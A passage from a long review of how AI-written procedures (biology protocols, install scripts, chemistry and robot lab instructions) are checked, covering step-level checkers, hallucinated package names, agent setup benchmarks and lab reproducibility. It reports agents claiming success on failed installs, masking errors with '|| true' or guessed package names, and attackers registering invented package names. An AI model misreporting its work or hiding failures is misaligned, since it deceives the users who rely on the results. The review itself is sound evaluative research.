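Whether a step is correct can also depend on earlier steps. "Incubate at 37 °C overnight" is sensible for growing bacteria but would ruin an enzyme that has to stay frozen, and the contents of the tube may be named only in an earlier step. *ContextPRM* (2025) trained a checker on how well steps fit together instead of on whether each is individually correct, and reports gains in subjects outside maths. Checking fit alone would not be enough to catch a wrong temperature of 54 °C in a hamburger recipe, because it is consistent with the other steps.

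Another difficulty is that a procedure can have more than one valid version. A checker can assess two different proofs of the same theorem by following the logic of each, but it can't use logic alone to determine whether 30 minutes of incubation is enough when the reference says 45.

The outcome is usually unknown as well, because the check takes place before anyone follows the procedure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, argues that feedback on steps is necessary in fields such as medicine and science, where outcomes are slow or costly to verify. To label the hamburger recipe by the Math-Shepherd method, someone would have to finish it eight times after step 8, serve each batch to a group of guests and wait to see whether they stayed well. Most batches of beef carry few dangerous bacteria, so at least one group probably would stay well, which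 is enough to make the hard label for 54 °C "good".

Lightman and colleagues labelled each solution only up to its first mistake, and ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find that mistake. This makes sense in maths, where everything after a wrong result is suspect. But a recipe can have two unrelated faults, such as giving the wrong temperature in step 8 and reusing the raw-meat plate in step 9, and a cook needs to know about both.

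### How BioPRM works

Shao and colleagues built BioPRM to judge each step of a biology protocol separately. It receives the scientific request and the complete protocol, with a marker at the end of each step, but no reference procedure. The underlying model is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that the researchers had already adapted to write protocols.

Llama processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the end of step 3, a list of 4,096 numbers, reflects only steps 1 to 3. Only the state at the end of the last step reflects the whole protocol. BioPRM therefore joins the two lists before judging step 3. In the gel protocol from the previous section, the eight wells in step 2 can be recognized as a problem only from the twelve samples in step 4. After the first stage of training, leaving out the final state lowered F1 from 76.4% to 73.2%.

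From these states, BioPRM produces three outputs:

- for each step, a score for how likely it is to be wrong
- for each step, the most likely type of error if it is wrong: action, material, quantity or condition, or missing state
- for the whole protocol, a separate score for whether it contains any error

The third output can contradict the first because nothing keeps them consistent. For example, a protocol could fail overall with no step flagged, in which case a biologist would at least know to read it again.

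In the first of two training stages, BioPRM learns all three outputs from 22,423 labelled protocols. The second stage adds pairs of protocols that answer the same request and differ in one field of one step. For example, the gel runs at 100 V in one protocol and at 5 V in the other. Everything else is identical, so BioPRM can't use topic, length or writing style to tell the two apart.

For each version, let *d* be BioPRM's score for "wrong" minus its score for "correct" at the step that differs. The gap between the altered and the original version is

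Δ = *d*(altered) − *d*(original),

and the penalty, or loss, that training tries to reduce is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss is 0.13 if the altered step scores 2 points higher than the original, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 2.13 if the original scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the wrong version's score above the right one's, but widening an already wide gap reduces the loss only slightly. The researchers add a tenth of this loss to the losses from the first stage.

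The second training stage, which used the pairs, raised F1 only from 76.4% to 76.9%. With only one training run of each version, that difference could be chance. Continuing the training without the pairs lowered F1 to 74.0%, so the pairs may mainly have kept further training from lowering F1.

They also do little for missing steps. A protocol with a step deleted can't form a pair because it has a different number of steps. Only 198 of the 10,586 pairs involve a state error, and BioPRM found and correctly named 49% of the state errors in the test. This gap is serious if omissions are as common in model-written protocols as the evidence suggests.

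### How much better it is than a general model

Shao and colleagues compared BioPRM with general models and with two checkers built for other material. One, from *VersaPRM* (2025), was trained on reasoning from many subjects, and the other, Med-PRM, checks medical reasoning. The test had 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps.

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 85.0% | 76.9% |
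| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 67.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 43.5% |
| VersaPRM | 51.0% | 32.5% | 39.7% |
| Med-PRM, adapted to the task | 38.1% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Flagging every step | 100% | 11.5% | 20.6% |
| Med-PRM, unchanged | 2.9% | 9.7% | 4.5% |

Medical training did not carry over to biology protocols. The unchanged Med-PRM had a stricter cut-off than BioPRM, set to keep false alarms below 5%, which explains some of its low recall. But changing the cut-off would not have fixed the problem, because when Med-PRM scored a random wrong step and a random correct step, it rated the wrong one as more suspect only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. VersaPRM did so 79% of the time, so training on many subjects seems to transfer better than training on a single related one.

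BioPRM's lead over the general models is harder to interpret. It was trained on thousands of errors made by the same process as the test errors, while the general models were given none. It could have learned which kinds of change the researchers' software tends to make and which differences the researchers label as harmless. The researchers also chose its cut-off to maximise F1 on similar protocols.

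The general models, by contrast, were told to answer with a single digit and no reasoning. On ProcessBench, the models that reasoned first were the best at finding errors. Shao and colleagues also used one fixed set of instructions, and Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that the choice of prompt affected the accuracy of all six models they tested. Neither GPT-6-luna nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model. BioPRM led GPT-6-luna by 29 points and the best general model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-flash-next, by 19.

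The general models and BioPRM were also scored on slightly different sets of steps. The published rates imply that about 9.5% of the steps in the general models' set were wrong, compared with 11.5% in BioPRM's, perhaps because only valid replies counted. If the percentages were the same, GPT-6-luna's F1 would be about 51%, which would not change the ranking.

The labels may also favour BioPRM. Two people with biological expertise reviewed each protocol that the researchers had collected themselves, but nobody rechecked those from SciRecipe, an existing dataset. A language model inserted the errors in the SciRecipe protocols and proposed the labels. If a general model flagged a real fault that was not labelled, it lost points for a false alarm. BioPRM was trained on labels with the same gaps, so it may have been less likely to flag such faults.

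The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to find errors of a known kind, but weak evidence that it has more biological knowledge than GPT-6-luna or would outperform it on a new chatbot-written protocol. The training may carry over to such protocols, since training on planted errors also helped LabCompiler with errors that students had made. But BioPRM's test protocols were short, and only 32 of them contained more than one error.

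BioPRM's F1 also can't be ranked against scores from other fields, because the baselines differ. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, a 2026 paper on software testing, reports a step checker with an F1 of 79.7%, slightly above BioPRM's. But its published figures imply that always predicting the class being scored would get an F1 of about 73% on that test, compared with 21% for flagging every step in the biology protocols.

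Step labels added little when the task was to judge a whole protocol. Shao and colleagues trained a second checker only on whether each protocol contained an error. It scored 91.8% on a measure that averages precision over all cut-offs, compared with 93.5% for BioPRM. Uesato and colleagues found something similar in maths, where training with or without step labels gave similar results on final answers. The main benefit of step labels is that the checker can show the biologist where in the protocol to look for an error.

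### A place to record what is missing

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker for doctors' notes that handles omissions more directly. It was trained on notes that a model had written from conversations between doctors and patients. Each sentence counts as a step. An extra step for completeness follows the sentences about each medical problem, and another comes at the end of the note. If a note leaves out a scan that the doctor ordered, the completeness step can get a low score even when every sentence is right. A canning recipe could have a similar step after the instructions for the canner, where a checker could flag a missing instruction to vent the steam.

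Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write false, invented or unhelpful statements, replaced parts of good notes with them, and deleted other parts at random. Their checker then picked the good note over the faulty ones in 98.8% of 80 cases, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, a difference of four notes. When it had to choose the note that physicians preferred from three that a model had written without planted errors, it was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini and 33% for guessing. A checker can therefore score nearly perfectly on planted errors and much lower on notes as models actually write them. The lower score doesn't mean that the checker missed nearly half the errors, because physicians' preferences depend on style as well as accuracy.

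## Install scripts and commands tested by running them

Anyone can test an install script by running it on a disposable machine and inspecting the result, which is called an execution check. A step checker that reads a protocol or a doctor's note, by contrast, has to predict which steps will go wrong. The disposable machine is usually a container, a sealed-off environment that software such as Docker creates in seconds, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. If the script breaks the machine, the tester deletes that machine and starts another.

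Testing software by running it is far cheaper than testing a recipe. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that installs software projects. On one set of tasks, the agent averaged 21 minutes and $0.30 per project, including repairs and a final run from a clean start.

A tester can inspect the result of an install script more closely than the result of a recipe. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes checks that inspect the finished container for the required files, folders and settings, then run commands to confirm that the software works.

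### One script and six checks

Suppose a chatbot writes this script to draw a chart of a shop's monthly sales.

1. Create a separate folder for the project's packages: `python3 -m venv env`
2. Install pandas, a common package for handling tables: `env/bin/pip install pandas`
3. Install a charting package: `env/bin/pip install sales-chart-example`
4. Make a folder for the charts: `mkdir charts`
5. Draw the chart: `env/bin/python draw.py sales.csv charts`

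A package is code that somebody has published for others to use. The `pip` command downloads packages from PyPI, the public registry for Python, where anyone with an email address can publish. Here the chatbot made up the package in step 3, and the other four steps are fine.

A **syntax check** (`bash -n`) reads the script without running it. It would find an unclosed quotation mark, but it would not flag step 3, which is a well-formed command.

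A **package lookup** checks whether a package name exists on PyPI. It catches a wrong name only if nobody has registered it, because the lookup succeeds for any registered name.

A **pinned version and checksum** restrict `pip` to one file. The checksum is calculated from the file's contents, and `pip` won't install a file whose checksum differs. This catches a package that has changed since someone approved it. If the chatbot made up the checksum, it wouldn't match any file, so the installation would stop. But if a tool copies the checksum from whatever PyPI offers today, `pip` will accept the stranger's package.

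A **dry run** (`pip install --dry-run`) shows what `pip` would install and reports when two packages need conflicting versions of a third. For some packages, `pip` has to run the publisher's code to get the list of dependencies, so even a dry run of an unknown package belongs on a disposable machine.

A **container run** finds faults that appear only in use, such as a missing system library or a step in the wrong order. It also exposes an empty package uploaded by the stranger, because step 3 succeeds but step 5 fails. It can miss a package that draws the chart and also steals passwords, because every step succeeds.

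A **before-and-after comparison** of the machine's files, permissions and scheduled tasks shows what the script changed. Step 3 should change little outside the `env` folder, so a new program that starts with the computer would stand out. Data that the package sends elsewhere won't appear unless the tester also records network traffic, and a package that waits a week before acting may look harmless.

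| Check | If nobody has registered the name | If a stranger has registered it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Package lookup | Finds it | Misses it |
| Version and checksum | Finds it | Finds it unless the checksum comes from the stranger's file |
| Dry run | Finds it | Usually misses it |
| Container run | Finds it | Finds it if the package doesn't do the job |
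| Before and after | Adds little, because the script stops at step 3 | Finds it if the package makes a visible change |

None of these checks can confirm that a package is the one the script needs. Someone has to look up the package name in a source the chatbot did not write, such as the software's official documentation.

### Invented package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They checked the 2.23 million packages the models named against lists from PyPI and npm, the Python and JavaScript package registries, and found that 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

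Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Voting among several answers could remove the names that never came back, but not those that came back every time. A spelling check would not help much, because only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

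If models repeatedly invent the same package name, an attacker can find it by asking them common questions, then publish harmful code under that name. The next person who runs a model's script that uses the name installs the attacker's code. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept suggesting a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. He published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, though automated systems that copy or scan new packages may account for some of the downloads.

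Newer commercial models are not obviously better than the best model of 2024 at avoiding invented package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put Spracklen and colleagues' questions to five models in April and collected 199,840 answers. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3.6% for the best model in the earlier study. Many answers name no packages, so only 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained an invented one. For DeepSeek V3.2, the open model, 4.8% of names were invented, which is within the range of the commercial models. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

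The models answered without searching the web, and searching could remove many of these errors. But the questions may have been in their training data, which would make the rates look too low. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that an average of 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist, and that retrieval, which supplies relevant information before the model answers, lowered this to 11.5%.

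Even a simple lookup can raise false alarms. An earlier version of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because it counted some correct import lines as invented packages. In Python, the name in the code can differ from the package name, as with `import yaml`, which needs the package PyYAML. The earlier version also used an old list that lacked some packages.

Accepting a package name because it exists is the more dangerous mistake. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, people registered 25 (about 1%) within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The registration rate is low, and some registrants may have been researchers protecting the names. But *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small local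 models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes, so a lookup would have accepted them. Churilov's rates also exclude cases where a model suggests an existing package that is wrong for the job.

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether four models could tell their own invented package names from real ones, and three did so more than 75% of the time. Yet when the researchers had DeepSeek's 2023 coding model check its names and rewrite its answers, its rate of invented names fell only from 16.1% to 13.0%. Further training on valid names cut the rate to 2.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

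### Installing a whole project

A large project may need dozens of packages, a database and particular versions of several programming languages. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tests agents on 93 installation tasks on a bare Linux system, each with a command that checks for success. Depending on the model it used, OpenHands, a general coding agent, set up 38.9% to 57.4% of the software projects and 20.0% to 53.3% of the local databases.

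*EnvBench* (2025) was much harder. The best method installed 6.69% of its 329 Python projects and 29.47% of its 665 projects in Java and related languages. The benchmark checks the Python projects with static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and the others by compiling them.

In 2026, Li and colleagues' agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored far higher on part of SetupBench and three other benchmarks. It made three attempts at each project, and the published counts show how much the score depends on which attempts are included.

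| Benchmark | What counts as success | At least one attempt | Average attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench, 54 projects | A chosen command reports success | 91% | 73% | 46% |
| Installamatic, 40 projects | At least one of the project's tests passes | 93% | 80% | 55% |
| Repo2Run, 420 projects | The machine can run the tests, or just list them | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| ExecutionAgent, 50 projects | The expected numbers of tests pass, fail and skip | 80% | 67% | 46% |

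The headline scores count a project as a success if at least one of three attempts works. That is fair if the user has a reliable test and can keep trying, but someone who runs the agent once should expect the average score. The benchmark with the strictest test also has the lowest score, though its projects may be harder. Under Installamatic's rule, an installation passes if one test works, even if the other 200 fail.

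Omissions were again the most common problem. Li and colleagues classified 904 failed attempts and found that 45.6% lacked a package or another component the project needed. Another 17.5% had conflicting components.

A wrong version can be harder to trace because it may install without an error. In one case, the agent successfully installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. But the project's web interface relied on an older method of hashing (calculating fingerprints of data) that this version no longer supported. Seven commands later, a correct command failed as a result.

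*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. Agents had to install the software behind published research on a fresh virtual machine, and a hidden program then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the 51 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47.1% and GPT-5.4-Mini 7.8%. Newer models would probably pass more.

The first part of the hidden test searched the output for general signs of trouble, such as crashes and missing packages, and the second checked for the results that the experiment should produce. Of the 181 failures, 54.7% passed the first part, so a tester who looked only for error messages would have accepted them.

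In 102 of the failures, the agent stopped on its own rather than running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent installing software for adapting language models tested the main package on a toy example, which worked, and stopped. The real experiment failed immediately because it needed another package that the toy example did not use.

### What a successful run misses

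The sales script could end with a line to clear out temporary files, `rm -rf "$BUILD/"*`, which deletes everything in the folder whose location is stored under the name BUILD. The line works on the test machine, where someone has set BUILD, but on a machine where nobody has, the location is blank and the command tries to delete everything on the disk. The fault depends on what the command receives, as it did with the command that emptied the website's database.

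Running the script on a second, fresh machine would expose this fault, as would adding `set -u` at the top, which stops the script when it uses an unset variable. But a container holds no personal files, so a script that deletes too much may still finish without an error. A tester can put dummy documents in the container and check that they are still there afterward.

A command can also weaken security without breaking anything. Suppose step 5 fails with "permission denied", and the chatbot adds `chmod -R 777 charts`. The chart now appears, but every user of the computer can change or delete the files in that folder. The before-and-after comparison would list the new permissions, but somebody still has to recognise them as a problem.

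Studies of AI-written programs suggest that this gap is large. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading models on requests that described what the software should do but did not mention the security risk. Their code passed the functional tests 73.6% to 91.3% of the time, but no model's code passed both the functional and security tests more than 25.1% of the time. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57% of its tasks, but 79.3% of those solutions were insecure, so only about 12% of the tasks ended with correct and secure code.

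Both studies tested program code, and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* chose tasks where the code had to avoid a known kind of weakness, so these figures don't mean that four in five install scripts are insecure. The security tests look only for weaknesses their designers had in mind, so code that passes may have others. Neither result shows how many of the faults a human expert would have found by reading the code.

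A script may also work only on the machine where the agent wrote it. An agent often fixes problems by typing extra commands, and if it doesn't add them to the script, the next user won't have them. Li and colleagues tested this by stopping their agent from saving its repairs. It still got 66.7% of the SetupBench projects through its own checks on the original machine. When the finished scripts ran on a clean machine, only 25.9% passed the benchmark's test, compared with 90.7% for the normal agent. A script should run once from start to finish on a fresh machine before anyone relies on it.

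### Repairs and workarounds

When step 3 of the sales script fails because the package does not exist, the right fix is to find the correct package or write the chart code without one. But an agent could add `|| true`, which makes the script continue as if the command had worked, or try similar names until one installs. Guessing names is the most dangerous workaround because it replaces an obvious error with an unknown package that passes the lookup.

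No study in this area appears to have measured how often agents do this with invented packages, but Wang and colleagues compared what agents did after other failed commands. Agents read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in runs that eventually succeeded and 36% of the time in runs that failed. In the failed runs, they more often repeated the command or kept waiting. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since an agent has less to try when an error has no obvious fix.

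Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, planted errors in the installation instructions of 323 projects. The errors included wrong versions, misspelt file paths and steps in the wrong order. An agent using Claude 4 produced the most working installations. It described 52.2% of the errors correctly and suggested a correct fix for 47.3%, but only 22.9% of its scripts worked. Some instructions contained several errors, and one unrepaired error was enough to make the script fail. In other cases, agents suggested the right fix but left it out of the script, or introduced a new fault.

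Kuang and colleagues kept a planted error only if the faulty instructions made the installation fail. This rule ensured that every error mattered, but it excluded harmful commands that run without failing, such as `chmod 777`. An agent could therefore score 100% on this test without ever noticing such commands.

Even an agent that responds to the error message may repair the wrong step. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs that needed only a simple fix but no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they treated the symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how much to change. Those fixes still passed the agents' own tests. These were the hardest cases for agents, so they don't show how often this happens.

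To fix an earlier step, an agent may have to undo everything that followed. Li and colleagues' agent saves a copy of the machine after each stage and can return to a copy when a later failure seems to come from an earlier stage. It did this in 20 cases, and 14 of them ended in a working installation. In one case, a test of the Cassandra database failed because of a component from two stages earlier, which patching the test would have left in place.

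An error that produces no message is much less likely to be repaired. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents develop software in stages and found that they did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of stages after a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Even when the agents' own tests covered every requirement, the software failed the hidden tests in 45% of stages, sometimes because the agent had written the wrong expected result into a test.

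Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same problem in chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests one at a time but only 51% in chains. They moved on to the next request once their own tests passed, and a request that followed an undetected mistake failed about twice as often. Reviewing the code did not reliably reveal these mistakes, but an outside check raised the completion rate. For a simple outside check of the sales script, the user could prepare a small file of sales with known totals before seeing the script, then compare those totals with the finished chart.

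## Chemistry and laboratory procedures tested by machines and chemists

Testing a laboratory procedure by running it uses far more resources and carries far more risk than testing an install script. A failed synthesis uses up chemicals and working days, and it can injure a chemist or damage a robot, so it makes sense to first check the procedure's wording or simulate its movements on a computer.

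### Translation into a formal language

A chemist can follow "add some of the solution to the beaker", but instructions for a robot must specify which solution, how much and which beaker. XDL, the chemical description language, has a separate place for each of these details. An XDL file lists the equipment and chemicals, then the actions in order. Here is a step from a school demonstration in which red cabbage juice changes colour, followed by a possible XDL version.

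- Before: Add 40 g of red cabbage solution into a beaker.
- After: `<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="red cabbage solution" amount="40 g"/>`

In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) describe CLAIRify, in which a language model writes the XDL and a simple program checks it. The program rejects actions that don't exist, vessels or chemicals missing from the lists, and actions that lack a required parameter or include one they don't accept. If the model wrote `quantity` instead of `amount` in the step above, the program would report that `Add` has no such parameter. After a rejection, the model receives its faulty XDL with the list of errors and tries again, up to ten times.

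To correct a procedure, the model needs both the latest list of errors and its own faulty XDL. On ten test procedures, telling it only that the XDL was wrong never led to a valid version. Giving it the list without the faulty XDL worked for three of the ten, and giving it both worked for all ten.

CLAIRify produced valid XDL for 105 of 108 published syntheses, although it used GPT-3, which is now long out of date. An older translator based on fixed rules did so for 92. When chemists compared the two programs' translations, they preferred CLAIRify's in 75 cases and the older program's in 13.

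Most of the errors the checking program caught were mistakes in using XDL. Of 642 errors in the 108 syntheses, 600 were missing parameters, parameters in the wrong place or wrong labels. Only 15 involved a vessel or chemical that was not on the lists.

The program doesn't check whether the chemistry is right, so it would pass a step that called for 400 g of cabbage juice, or one that added baking soda instead of vinegar, turning the juice blue instead of pink. Skreta and colleagues report that CLAIRify sometimes reused a vessel without washing it or wrote "boiling point" where a robot needs a number.

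One of the translations they present as a good example also seems to contain a serious error. The original procedure cools one solution to 0 °C and then adds a second solution drop by drop. Every line of CLAIRify's version is valid XDL, but it cools the vessel meant for the second solution while that vessel is still empty, and later transfers its contents without an instruction to do so slowly. Chemists often use cooling and slow addition to stop a reaction from overheating, so this error could be harmful.

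### Simulating the robots

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested procedures in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a robotic laboratory. The task was a form of PCR in which a dye glows if the DNA is copied. One robot fills a plate, a plastic tray of small wells, and an arm carries it to four other machines. These seal the plate, heat and cool it, peel off the seal and measure the light.

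Six models each translated the procedure from English into robot commands. Five of them left out the commands to open the heating machine and the plate reader before the arm inserts the plate. In a real laboratory, the arm would have pushed the plate against a closed device, ruining the experiment and possibly damaging the equipment. GPT-5's first draft had no errors.

| Model | F1 of the first draft | Simulated runs until none failed |
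|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82% | 3, with a necessary step still missing |

Claude Opus 4.1's 94% is another high average that does not show a critical failure. Its draft had 16 of the 18 necessary commands but lacked the two that open the machines.

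The laboratory's control software would not have caught this. It checks that each robot exists and can perform the requested action, but not whether a lid is open. The simulator does, through a repair loop:

1. The simulated robots carry out the commands until two objects collide, a plate is missing or a movement is out of reach.
2. The simulator stops and describes the problem in English, naming the objects involved.
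3. The model reads the message and rewrites the commands.
4. The loop repeats until a run finishes without an error, and a researcher then reviews the science.

When the simulator reported one closed device, the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also corrected the other one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported device, so they needed another run to find the second.

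Hsu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own work without the simulator. They gave it a faulty plan that left two plates in the reader at once. On review, the model identified the conflict and moved one plate, then found that this plate blocked the second one's path and moved it again. It then declared the protocol ready, but the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices, and some plates were turned the wrong way. This was one model on one difficult plan, but the result fits the evidence on state. The model caught the conflict between two plates that the text mentioned but missed the machines' closed lids, which no step mentioned.

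*BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) reports a similar weakness. When models had to write the condition expected after each laboratory step, such as whether a lid is open, the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had an F1 of only 46%. Actions are easier to extract because protocols usually name them with a verb.

A simulated run can also succeed when the experiment would fail. The third version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's procedure passed every check but omitted peeling the seal off the plate, a step the plate reader needs for a correct measurement. A researcher had to tell the model about the missing step. The simulator tracks solid objects but not liquids, chemical reactions or living cells.

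Hsu and colleagues ran one PCR protocol from their system on the real robots. The test wells glowed strongly, the control wells did not, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got doing the same test by hand. They did not physically run their second example, a cell-staining method. All six models translated it correctly at the first attempt, probably because it involved fewer machines. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

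### Code for real equipment

Few laboratories are fully automatic, so a useful translator must also assign some steps to people. LabCompiler, the system that Li and colleagues tested on protocol repair, does this after the repair stage. It breaks a protocol into 26 standard actions. For example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are in use. The software groups actions that one machine can perform in a row, then assigns each group to one of 45 devices or to a person.

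Li and colleagues measured how often the system chose the same device or person as an expert did (first column below). They also measured the share of groups meant for a machine whose code respected the device's limits and passed its simulator, where one was available (second column). For the third column, two model judges graded from 0 to 100 how faithfully the code carried out the intended experiment.

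| System | Right device or person | Executable code | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabCompiler | 74.7% | 63.3% | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 50.4% | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2% | 48.2% | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model inside LabCompiler | 47.7% | 29.4% | 25.5 |

LabCompiler's structure more than doubled the share of executable code that its underlying model produced, to 63.3%. That is still low for a whole protocol, because one with five automated groups would have about a 10% chance of compiling completely if failures were independent.

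Most of the loss probably occurs when LabCompiler turns its device-independent version of a protocol into commands for a particular machine. Judges gave the device-independent version about 95 out of 100 for preserving the operations, details and connections between steps, but the scores drop after the conversion.

Code can pass the device checks and still run an invalid experiment, because the checks only test whether the machine can do what the code specifies. For example, an incubator can be set to 4 °C even when the bacteria need 37 °C. The wrong temperature may come from the protocol, and code that follows the protocol exactly will repeat the error. The error may also arise when a correct protocol is translated into code, which the fidelity score is meant to reveal. Repairing the protocol first helps only with errors it already contained.

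The fidelity score of 53.8 is an average of marks for actions, conditions and logic, not the percentage of programs that were right. The score also depends on model judges, and Li and colleagues did not run the experiments to see whether they worked.

### Recognising hazards before a run

In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether 19 models could help people anticipate what could go wrong with a procedure before they try it with real chemicals. The test used 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. In one scene, students heat flammable liquids in open containers. The model has to list the risks, and its score depends on how many of the expected ones it includes.

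GPT-4o answered 86.6% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. The best model at identifying hazards in the scenes, GPT-4o-mini, scored 67.9%. As with the biology protocols, models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

GPT-4o-mini also led partly because it listed more hazards than other models did, which gave it more chances to match the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o beat it. A chemist has to read the whole list, and extra minor items can make the serious ones easier to miss.

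The models were weakest at identifying what could go wrong through improper operation, the area most closely related to wrong steps. They averaged 52.9% on this, compared with 70.3% on the most common hazards in a scene. They also did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. Their most common error on the multiple-choice questions was getting the priority of risks wrong.

GPT-4o also made a mistake when asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. It chose two that both damage the liver, but their effects only add up. Its explanation sounded reasonable enough that a reader without the relevant knowledge would have had little reason to doubt it.

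Zhou and colleagues found that giving models reference material through a standard retrieval system often lowered their scores, and that a chemistry agent with specialised tools gave inconsistent gains. Additional training helped the smaller models considerably.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. The test also doesn't measure how often models write dangerous instructions. A model can omit a hazard from a list and still write a safe procedure, or name the hazard and then give the wrong amount. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory should not have relied on one of these models alone to assess hazards, since even the best missed about a third of what the answer key expected.

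### Procedures that chemists repeat before publication

The most direct check is for another chemist to follow the procedure. *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of methods for making organic compounds, publishes a procedure only after this check. Its *Instructions for Authors* requires authors to run every reaction at least twice at the scale they describe. An editor's laboratory then completes at least two successful runs of each step. The laboratory's yield, the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum, should generally be no more than about 5% below the authors'.

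The journal also asks for details that other papers often leave out, such as how quickly to add a chemical and how to equip each neck of a flask. Authors must give room temperature in degrees, which is useful because the term is imprecise. When Hsu and colleagues' models had to supply a value for room temperature in the cell-staining protocol, their values ranged from 22 to 25 °C.

A missing detail can spoil a synthesis even when everything in the text is true. Scientific American describes a group of chemists who repeated a published method and got less product than reported. One problem was that the paper did not make clear how strictly they needed to keep air out of the reaction.

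The editors' failures to reproduce submitted results provide a rough human baseline. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) puts the rejection rate for 1982 to 2005 at about 12%. In *Reproducibility in Chemical Research*, Bergman and Danheiser (2016) report that from 2010 to 2016, the journal rejected 7.5% of submitted articles because an editor's laboratory could not reproduce the reported results closely enough.

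Bergman and Danheiser point out that this is a favourable baseline. The authors know that someone will check their work, they write in unusual detail, and they help if the editor has trouble. According to Depth-First, the journal also screens proposals and reviews the full procedure before checking begins. Ordinary published procedures would probably fail more often.

The 7.5% rejection rate also leaves out procedures that the editors fixed. According to the journal, checkers frequently have to change the reaction conditions, and the published version includes the change. The share of submissions with at least one faulty or incomplete step must therefore be higher than 7.5%, though the journal's figures don't show by how much.

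A rejected procedure may still be safe and useful. It may make the right compound but less of it than the authors reported. Bergman and Danheiser write that complete failure to repeat a published result is rare in chemistry. A good yield doesn't prove that a procedure is safe, so the journal also requires a hazard note covering every chemical used.

### Physical trials of model-written procedures

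In a few recent trials, researchers have carried out procedures that models wrote or helped to write. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports the clearest success, in which a model wrote scripts for a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine laboratory technique. The first scripts contained errors, such as the wrong name for a type of plate, but the model fixed them in one round after receiving the error messages. DNA sequencing confirmed that all three experiments then worked.

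Three successes out of three are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of three attempts.

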